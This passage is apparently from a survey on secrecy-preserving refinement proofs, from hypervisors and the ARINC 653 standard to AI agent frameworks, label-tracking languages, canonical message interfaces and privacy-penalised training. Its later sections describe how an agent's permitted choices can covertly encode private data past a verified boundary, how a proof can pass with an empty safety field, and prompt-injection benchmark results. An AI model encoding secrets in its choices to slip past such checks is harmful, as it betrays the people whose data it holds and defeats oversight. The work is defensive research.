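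In a faulty version of the update, the hypervisor writes the address of the wrong page to the table, then immediately corrects it. If the wrong page belongs to another virtual machine, a program on a second processor can read that machine's data before the correction. The final table is right, so a refinement proof that treats the locked code as one step would accept the faulty version.

Li and colleagues prevent this with transparent trace refinement. For data that others can read despite a lock, the developer lists what a reader could see while the locked code runs, omitting consecutive repeats. The implementation's list must be a sublist of the specification's. The correct update shows the old entry and then the new one, as the specification does. The faulty update also shows the wrong page between them, so it fails.

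The method also simplifies proofs. If a reader can see only the old entry and then the new one, the proof can treat each read as happening before or after the whole update. The developer can then reason about the locked code as one step.

### Flows that the policy allows

Transparent trace refinement works well when every virtual machine must be completely isolated, because then no step by one machine in the specification may change what another can observe. If the implementation reveals nothing beyond the specification, its machines are isolated too. But practical systems also need some deliberate information flows. For example, a virtual machine may give encrypted data to the untrusted part of the hypervisor to send over a network.

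Li and colleagues handle such flows with data oracles. When a program reads deliberately released data, their model replaces the real value with one that depends only on the reader's own state. The reader sees the same value whatever the sender wrote, so the usual proof of isolation works. They assume the virtual machines encrypt their network and disk data properly. This resembles Ryan and Schneider's advice on ciphers.

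Sun and colleagues object that someone has to audit the assumptions behind the oracles carefully, and that it is unclear what the proof guarantees about the real system. Li and colleagues can reply that their proof covers every value an oracle might return, and that it would still fail if an unencrypted secret were shared by mistake. But the proof depends on people correctly deciding which data to treat as released.

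Sun and colleagues also describe a case that transparent trace refinement would wrongly accept. A faulty policy check lets thread t₁ put a message directly into t₃'s queue, although the policy forbids t₁ from sending to t₃. The specification has a step with the same visible effect, in which t₂, which is allowed to send to t₃, puts the message there. The implementation therefore breaks the policy, but t₃ sees nothing that it could not also see under the specification.

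### Matching each step to a permitted one

To reject such cases, Sun and colleagues ask the developer for a step mapping. It labels each step of the implementation either as silent or as the counterpart of a particular step in the specification. The developer also says which implementation states correspond to which abstract states. When both levels have the same policy, as in their two case studies, the proof has to show that:

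1. The two systems start in corresponding states.
2. A silent step leaves the implementation in a state that corresponds to the same abstract state as before.
3. After any other step, the implementation's new state corresponds to the result of the matching abstract step.
4. The same thread performs both steps of a matched pair.
5. Two implementation states look alike to a thread exactly when the corresponding abstract states do.

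Together these conditions ensure that the implementation preserves the secrecy of the abstract system. After a silent step, the old and new states correspond to the same abstract state, so by the fifth condition no thread can tell them apart. Any other step changes what a thread can see only if the matching abstract step does too. Since the same thread performs both steps, the policy allows both flows or forbids both.

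The table traces the secure `send` as t₁ adds message B to a queue that already holds A. Thread t₂ cannot read its queue while t₁ holds the lock, so the proof uses an extra variable to record the queue's contents when it was last unlocked.

| Step | Queue in memory | Queue as t₂ last could see it | Matching abstract step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the queue | A | A | None (silent) |
| Store the message | A, B | A | None (silent) |
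| Unlock the queue | A, B | A, B | Add B to the queue |

The insecure version fails in two places. Its error code can differ between two states that correspond to the same abstract state, so the sender can distinguish states that should look alike. The step that increases the counter has no counterpart in the specification, so it would have to be silent, but t₁ can see it. In the faulty policy check example, t₁'s step cannot match t₂'s because the threads are different.

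Considering every possible order of steps on several processors would be impractical, so Sun and colleagues let developers analyse each processor separately. When analysing one processor, the developer can assume, for instance, that the others leave a queue alone while this one holds the queue's lock. The developer then checks that every processor meets the assumptions made about it.

Sun and colleagues exclude visible open choices from the specification, as the seL4 team did, and argue that several successful kernel proofs show this restriction is tolerable. Their method therefore protects against leaks caused by added detail, but still depends on the older remedy of excluding open choices.

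### Two leaks in an aviation standard

Sun and colleagues applied the method to ARINC 653, a standard for operating systems that keep aircraft applications in separate partitions. They translated the part of the 2019 multicore version that deals with queued messages into a formal model by hand, and found two covert channels:

- If the queue is full, the sender receives an error or a timeout. The receiver can therefore signal to the sender by emptying the queue or leaving it full, even when the policy allows messages in only one direction.
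- The send and receive services don't check that a port, the endpoint of a message channel, belongs to the partition using it. A program can guess the number of another partition's port and use it.

Both leaks in the multicore standard were already known from the single-core version. *Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels* (Zhao, Sanán and colleagues, 2017) had reported six leaks in the single-core standard and in three operating systems that implement it. The multicore standard itself describes services that leak, so refinement did not introduce the two leaks, and an implementation that followed the standard exactly would have them too.

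The repaired version checks who owns each port and discards messages when a queue is full. Sun and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that this version is secure. With the change to the queue, however, a sender's call no longer reports whether the message was lost. Applications that need this information would have to receive an acknowledgement through a channel the policy allows.

The second case study is a sealed-bid auction system, which must eventually release some secret information. Bidders may send information to the server, the server may send it to a publisher, and only the publisher may send it to bidders. While the auction is open, several threads can compare new bids with the highest bid so far and update that record, but bidders learn nothing from this. After the auction closes, the publisher announces either the highest bid or that no bid exceeded the reserve price. The proof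 shows that the implementation, with its locks and intermediate steps, releases bid information only through this announcement.

Li and colleagues also found flaws in their design that a refinement proof alone would have missed. In one early version, the hypervisor could assign a large page made up of 512 small ones after checking the owner of only the first. If a specification includes the same inadequate check, code that refines it will be correct but insecure. They found most of the bugs while proving noninterference.

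### How much work the proofs added

The table gives the reported effort for each project. Li and colleagues wrote their proofs in Coq.

| Project | Size of what was proved | Total effort | Part that concerns secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (Murray and colleagues) | 8,830 lines of C | 51 person-months | 23 months on removing visible choices, 26 on the secrecy proof, 2 on the scheduler |
| KVM hypervisor (Li and colleagues) | 3,800 lines of C and assembly | 2 person-years, after 1 spent restructuring the code | 4,800 of 32,700 lines of Coq |
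| ARINC 653 messages (Sun and colleagues) | 260-line model | 4 weeks | 48 of 953 lines of proof |
| Auction (Sun and colleagues) | 202-line model | 3 weeks | 46 of 719 lines of proof |

For seL4, making the specification more definite took nearly as long as proving it secure. Murray and colleagues still consider this worthwhile because they estimate that proving secrecy directly for the C code would have taken more than 25 person-years. The 51 person-months spent on this work do not include the original refinement proof, which the approach required.

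Sun and colleagues conclude that preserving secrecy adds little work to an ordinary refinement proof. Their figures support this for small models in which locks protect all the shared data, since unlocking then gives an obvious place to match the specification. The 48 and 46 lines cover only the checks on the step mapping and on what each thread can see. They do not measure the time needed to find a suitable specification, which was a large part of the effort for seL4.

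Later additions to a verified design can require less proof work. Zhao and colleagues proved a specification of partitions and messages secure, then refined it by adding processes and their scheduling. They reused the existing security proofs and had to check only the new variables and events. A refinement that added neither needed no new security proof, because their definition of secrecy already ruled out leaving visible choices open.

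## Learned policies that carry out a boundary specification

A trained system may also make the choices that a specification leaves open. In machine learning, a policy is the rule, possibly random, that such a system uses to choose its next action or message. (A security policy instead states who may learn what.) Developers often train a policy by rewarding good results rather than writing the rule themselves, so they may not know what the rule is. To limit what the system can do, they can put software between it and the outside world to let through only the actions or messages listed in a boundary specification.

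Suppose an assistant can read its owner's medical records and has to book a meeting at 10:00 or 11:00. The boundary specification permits both times. Training might produce a policy that picks 10:00 exactly when the owner has a certain diagnosis. Every booking obeys the specification, but a colleague who knows the rule can tell from the calendar whether the owner has the diagnosis. The policy has replaced `v :∈ {10, 11}` with a function of the secret `h`, as a programmer might.

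### A guarantee that holds for every policy

Developers can prove boundary software correct without knowing anything about the policy behind it. Moon and Varshney (2026) do this in *Containment Verification* for agent frameworks, the ordinary programs that pass an AI model's requests on to files, tools and networks. They describe the framework in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic proof checker, and represent the AI as a procedure with no code, so the checker has to allow for every action the procedure could return.

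Their specification is a rule about single steps. It accepts or rejects each combination of the state before the step, the action that the AI requests, the event that the framework emits and the state afterwards. When the framework refuses a request, it emits an event with no outside effect. The argument has three parts:

1. An abstract model of the framework obeys the rule for every possible sequence of requests.
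2. Every step of the detailed model matches a step of the abstract one with the same request.
3. Whenever the abstract step obeys the rule, the matching detailed step obeys it too.

It follows that every event obeys the rule, however capable the AI is and however its developers trained it.

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small framework for agents built on language models. The verified version reads files only inside one folder, calls only tools on an approved list, and stops after a fixed number of steps. Language models wrote the specification and the proofs, and Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through the framework.

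The guarantee assumes that the AI has no other way to affect the outside world. It doesn't cover timing and other side channels, or properties of content such as whether a message is true. A proof can also succeed because part of the specification checks nothing. In one trial, the template for the specification had no field for a sensitive action the agent could take. A language model that could see the framework's code left the nearest field empty, so part of the safety rule had nothing to check. The specification still passed all three of Moon and Varshney's quality tests.

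### What permitted choices can reveal

Because the rule concerns one step at a time, obeying it is a trace property, and every policy run inside the framework has that property. Secrecy, however, depends on comparing runs. Moon and Varshney do not discuss this difference, but their proof cannot establish that a policy's choices reveal nothing, because it covers every policy, including those whose permitted choices depend on private data.

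Suppose the approved folder contains two public reports and a private note, and an agent may open the reports in either order. A policy might open the longer report first only when the note mentions a certain name. Each read obeys the rule, but anyone who can see the order learns whether the note mentions the name. The possible leak grows with the number of choices. An agent that chooses 20 times from four permitted actions can produce 4²⁰ sequences, enough to encode 40 bits.

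Moon and Varshney list the theft of private context among the failures their method can prevent. The method can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved address, but an approved recipient may still learn something from the agent's choice of permitted request. Moon and Varshney recommend a narrower interface because a proof is of little use if the agent may run any command. A shorter list of permitted actions also leaves less room for choices that depend on a secret.

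Another idea is to check whether a system's messages have the same statistical distribution as those of an approved system. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta et al., 2026) proves that matching the distributions for every task does not determine how much the messages depend on private data, unless each task determines either the message or the rest of the private data. The paper connects this problem to the refinement paradox.

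### Whether ordinary training produces such leaks

A policy trained only for reward can copy a secret without anyone intending it. In *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients*, Cundy and Ermon (2020) trained a simulated assistant to connect its owner to websites through one of four servers, which it could choose freely. The owner had one of four internet addresses, and the server matching that address gave the fastest connection and the highest reward.

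The trained policy always chose the matching server, so each action revealed the address. Cundy and Ermon measured a leak of 1.38 nats out of a possible 1.39 (one nat is about 1.44 bits). In the notation used here, training had turned `v :∈ T` into `v := h`, because copying `h` earned the most reward.

Pandey and colleagues tested a language model that received instructions but no extra training. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model with public weights, read made-up records of technical incidents and wrote messages assigning each incident to one of 16 routes. The records also contained administrative details, which the instructions told the model not to disclose. It still stated at least one of these details in 18.8 per cent of its messages. Pandey and colleagues estimate that its generated text carried about 0.26 bits of information about a private bit in the record. When the instructions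 asked for the details instead, the figures were 61.1 per cent and 0.74 bits.

These results show that leaks can arise without a malicious developer, but neither shows that training makes a choice depend on a secret when nothing rewards that dependence. In the server example, the reward depended directly on the secret. The language model often included information it was supposed to leave out, which is a simpler failure than signalling through a choice between equally good messages. Both experiments are small. The server example may still be typical in having a reward that depends on the secret, since people usually give an assistant private information because it helps with the task.

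### Keeping secrets out of the conversation

Developers can try to prevent such leaks by withholding private data from the policy, but Cundy and Ermon warn that this is not enough if other inputs are correlated with that data. For example, a program that assigns shifts without access to employees' medical records may still reveal who is ill, because its inputs include when employees are available for work.

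Withholding data is also difficult when an agent needs it for part of its job. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) addresses this with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Every value has a label, which can mark it as secret, untrusted, both or neither. A conversation with a language model also has a label, which combines the labels of everything the program has sent to the model. Every reply gets the conversation's label, even if its text looks harmless. Tools that send email or money can check labels and block the action.

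The method does not have to work out how the model chose its words. Once a secret enters a conversation, LLMbda treats every later reply in that conversation as secret. A program that needs a public answer must therefore get it from a conversation that has not contained the secret. It can do this with two commands:

- `fork` runs part of the program on a temporary copy of the conversation and then restores the original.
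- `clear` empties the conversation.

In the meeting example, the program could fork the conversation, clear the copy and give the model only the public calendar before asking it for a time. The model could not base its answer on the diagnosis, because its context would not include the diagnosis.

Secrets must not decide *whether* a message enters a public conversation either. Suppose a program tells the model to remember that x is false, then sends a second message changing this to true only if a secret bit is 1. Labelling the conversation secret after the second message would not help when the bit is 0, because the program would never send that message and the conversation would stay public. LLMbda stops the run when the program tries to send the second message.

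Whether a program finishes can reveal a bit of information about the secret, so the security theorem allows for runs that do not finish. A program that always finishes satisfies probabilistic noninterference. For other programs, the probability of a visible result may vary with the secret, but only by as much as unfinished runs could account for. If at most 4 per cent of runs fail to finish for any secret, that probability can vary by at most four percentage points.

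To prove this, Garby and colleagues define a modified execution that skips any computation with a secret label and returns an empty value instead. The modified execution gives the same results for every secret and produces each visible result at least as often as the real one. Two real executions with different secrets can therefore differ only as much as their unfinished runs allow. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the theorem.

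Like Moon and Varshney's theorem, this one holds for every policy, but it also covers secrecy because it restricts the policy's inputs. It assumes that the model's replies depend only on the conversation. A model that had memorised the owner's diagnosis during training would violate this assumption, and clearing the conversation would not remove the diagnosis from the model.

Garby and colleagues also let a program relabel untrusted data as trusted, which they call endorsement. For example, a model might read an untrusted email and sort it into one of four categories. If the program accepts only those four answers, the email's writer can influence at most two bits of what happens next. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement does not weaken the protection of secrets, because it changes only the data's trust label.

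AgentDojo is a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent reads. On its banking tasks, with the language model GPT-5.2 and no attacks, an agent written in LLMbda completed 36 of 48 attempts. CaMeL, an earlier defence, completed 32 with its security checks off and 18 with them on. Across three language models, attacks succeeded against the LLMbda agent in two of 1,296 runs. These results suggest that developers can use LLMbda for realistic tasks. The attacks tested whether untrusted text could redirect the agent, so the results do not measure leaks through permitted choices.

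Labels can make an agent too cautious, because a conversation that includes secret or untrusted data is labelled accordingly and keeps the label until the program discards it. If an agent's first attempt at a task fails, even the error message may carry a label that blocks the next attempt. Garby and colleagues' agent therefore practises on an artificial bank account until its plan works, then uses the real one. *APPA* (2026) also finds that agents get stuck when labels can be added but never removed, and it replaces the usual abrupt stop with ways to recover. In its tests, agents completed between 64.2 and 91 per cent of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

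*GIF* (2026) argues that forbidding all influence is too strict for language models, since any word in a conversation may slightly affect any later one. It estimates how much a passage affects the output by making small changes to the model's internal representation of the passage and measuring how the output probabilities change. Developers can then block only the large effects. This permits more tasks than all-or-nothing labels do, but it no longer guarantees that nothing leaks.

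### One standard message for each task

If the policy has to see private data, developers can instead remove its freedom to choose between messages. Pandey and colleagues do this with a canonical interface, which converts every message into one of a fixed number of standard forms. In the incident example, "Urgent, the database is down again" and "DB outage, high severity" might both become "database, high". The receiver acts only on the standard form, so the conversion does not change its decisions, but it removes everything that the wording, punctuation or order of the original message could have conveyed.

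Having few standard forms is not sufficient, since a choice among 16 messages can still convey four bits. Pandey and colleagues therefore also require the message to be the right one for the task nearly all the time. Let R be the information that the task needs, N the remaining private data and C the standard message. If there are K possible messages and the wrong one appears with probability ε, then

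I(N; C | R) ≤ h₂(ε) + ε log₂(K − 1),

where h₂(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). The left side is the average number of bits that the message reveals about N to someone who already knows R.

The two terms on the right come from two things such an observer does not know in advance. Learning whether the message is right or wrong provides at most h₂(ε) bits on average. The message is wrong a fraction ε of the time, and learning which of the other K − 1 messages appeared then provides at most log₂(K − 1) more bits.

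With 16 messages and an error rate of 1 per cent, the first term is about 0.081 and the second, 0.01 × log₂ 15, is about 0.039. The message therefore reveals at most 0.12 bits about all the remaining private data. For a single private bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 within each task, Pandey and colleagues prove a tighter limit of 2ε, which is 0.02 bits here. The table shows how both limits grow with the error rate.

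| Wrong messages | Limit for all remaining private data (bits) | Limit for one balanced bit (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.015 | 0.002 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.20 |

If the policy makes no errors, the task determines the message, so the interface satisfies low determinism for an observer who is allowed to know the task. But the timing or form of any errors may still depend on private data.

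Pandey and colleagues tested the interface on messages from a sender they had designed to reveal the private bit. There were 17 possible outputs, one for each route and one for messages the receiver could not interpret. The sender routed 115 of 8,192 incidents incorrectly, an error rate of 1.40 per cent. The general formula limits the leak to 0.163 bits, and the formula for a balanced bit limits it to 0.028 bits. Before conversion, the receiver could recover the bit every time. Afterwards, the same method succeeded 49.95 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

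The limits apply to any sender, including one that shares a secret code with the receiver. A sender can leak more only by making more mistakes, which developers can count if they know the correct routes. But they need to measure the error rate of the system they use, because a low rate in one model does not limit what another can leak.

The interface protects only what the task does not need, so it still reveals an incident's route to the receiver, even when the route is sensitive. The formula covers only the content of a single message, not its timing or a long exchange. Pandey and colleagues exclude receivers that need free text, which rules out much of what people use language models for. A doctor's letter, for example, has no single correct wording that software could substitute.

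### Training a policy to leave the observer uncertain

When no standard form exists, developers can make secrecy part of the training objective. Cundy and Ermon reduce the reward by a penalty that grows with the mutual information between the secret and each action. In the server example, the resulting policy first bought access to a virtual private network, which made all four servers almost equally fast. It then used the same server every time, and the leak fell from 1.38 nats to 0.0047.

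The policy gave up some reward at the start so that its later choices did not need to depend on the secret. Cundy and Ermon compared it with a policy that used a standard privacy method based on adding random noise, which worked less well. At the highest noise level they tried, the noise-based policy leaked 0.11 nats and earned a total reward of 7.5, while theirs leaked 0.004 nats and earned 8.1.

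Shi, Udupa and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes*, set a minimum reward and then make the observer as uncertain as possible. The observer knows the policy and how the system works but sees only what sensors report. If Z is the secret, Y is the sequence of sensor readings, V is the expected reward and ζ is the minimum, the problem is to

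maximise H(Z | Y) subject to V ≥ ζ.

Training adjusts the policy to increase H(Z | Y) + λ(V − ζ). The weight λ rises while the reward V is below the minimum ζ and falls when V is above it. Standard methods add up a score for each step, but uncertainty about a secret depends on the whole sequence of readings. Shi and colleagues therefore derive how each change to the policy affects the probability of an entire sequence.

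In the main example, a robot moves around a grid for 12 steps, and five sensors each detect it 70 per cent of the time when it is in range. One policy hides whether the robot ends in a secret cell, and another hides which of three cells it started from. In another example, set on a small network of locations, the policy hides how much of a secret task the agent has completed.

| Secret | Uncertainty left (bits) | Greatest possible (bits) | Reward earned | Minimum reward |
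|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the robot ends in a secret cell | 0.888 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.3 |
| Where the robot started | 1.01 | 1.58 | 0.311 | 0.3 |
| Progress on the secret task | 1.115 | 1.585 | 0.207 | 0.2 |

The first policy reveals at most 0.112 bits, since the secret had at most one bit of uncertainty. The second reveals about 0.57 bits, because the robot has to pass some sensors to reach its goal. Higher rewards generally left the observer less uncertain, so the minimum reward partly determines how much secrecy is possible.

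These policies do more than act unpredictably. In the third example, an observer making the best possible guess about the agent's progress is wrong 38.4 per cent of the time. Shi and colleagues also trained policies that received extra reward for random behaviour but took no account of what the sensors can detect. With those policies, the observer was wrong only about 20 per cent of the time.

Memory can also help a policy preserve uncertainty. In a two-step example, an agent moves at random to one of two places, where a sensor has an even chance of identifying it at each step. If the agent waits one step before moving, the sensor gets one chance instead of two, and half a bit of uncertainty remains. A policy that cannot remember whether it has already waited leaves at most about 0.41 bits.

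Maximising uncertainty differs slightly from minimising leakage. If a robot never enters a secret cell, an observer who knows its policy is already certain of this and learns nothing more from the sensors. Cundy and Ermon's penalty would treat this policy as perfectly private, but Shi and colleagues' measure gives it the worst possible score. Their measure is closer to Morgan's view that a secret with only one possible value is no longer a secret.

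Training for secrecy gives weaker assurance than a proof about labels or a canonical interface, because it depends on how well developers can measure the leak. Cundy and Ermon showed this with a policy that controlled a moving particle. Their training method assumed that the hidden position followed a bell-shaped distribution, and by that measure the leak fell to zero. By a more flexible measure, the leak increased later in each run. Their main penalty also covers only what an observer could learn from a single action, and a series of actions may reveal more.

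Shi and colleagues' calculation avoids this problem in small examples, where they know all the probabilities. But the number of possible observation sequences grows very quickly, so larger systems require estimates from samples. Their training method may also settle on a policy that no small change can improve, even though a very different one would be better.

*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) applies a similar penalty to chains of language-model agents, where each agent has its own private data and passes its output to the next. A neural network estimates how much each output reveals about the private data of the agent that produced it. The estimate comes from the best test the network can find, so a low value may mean only that the network missed a leak.

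Asif and Amiri also bound how much the final output can reveal about all the agents' private data. For N agents with independent secrets, where agent i's output reveals at most εᵢ bits about its own secret, the bound is the sum of 2^(N−i) εᵢ over all agents. For five agents that each reveal at most 0.01 bits, the bound is 0.31 bits. This appears to be pessimistic, because if the public inputs are fixed, later agents cannot add information about earlier secrets, and the five leaks can total at most 0.05 bits. Asif and Amiri nevertheless report that leakage increased with chain length in their experiments, and recommend the strictest limits for the earliest agents.
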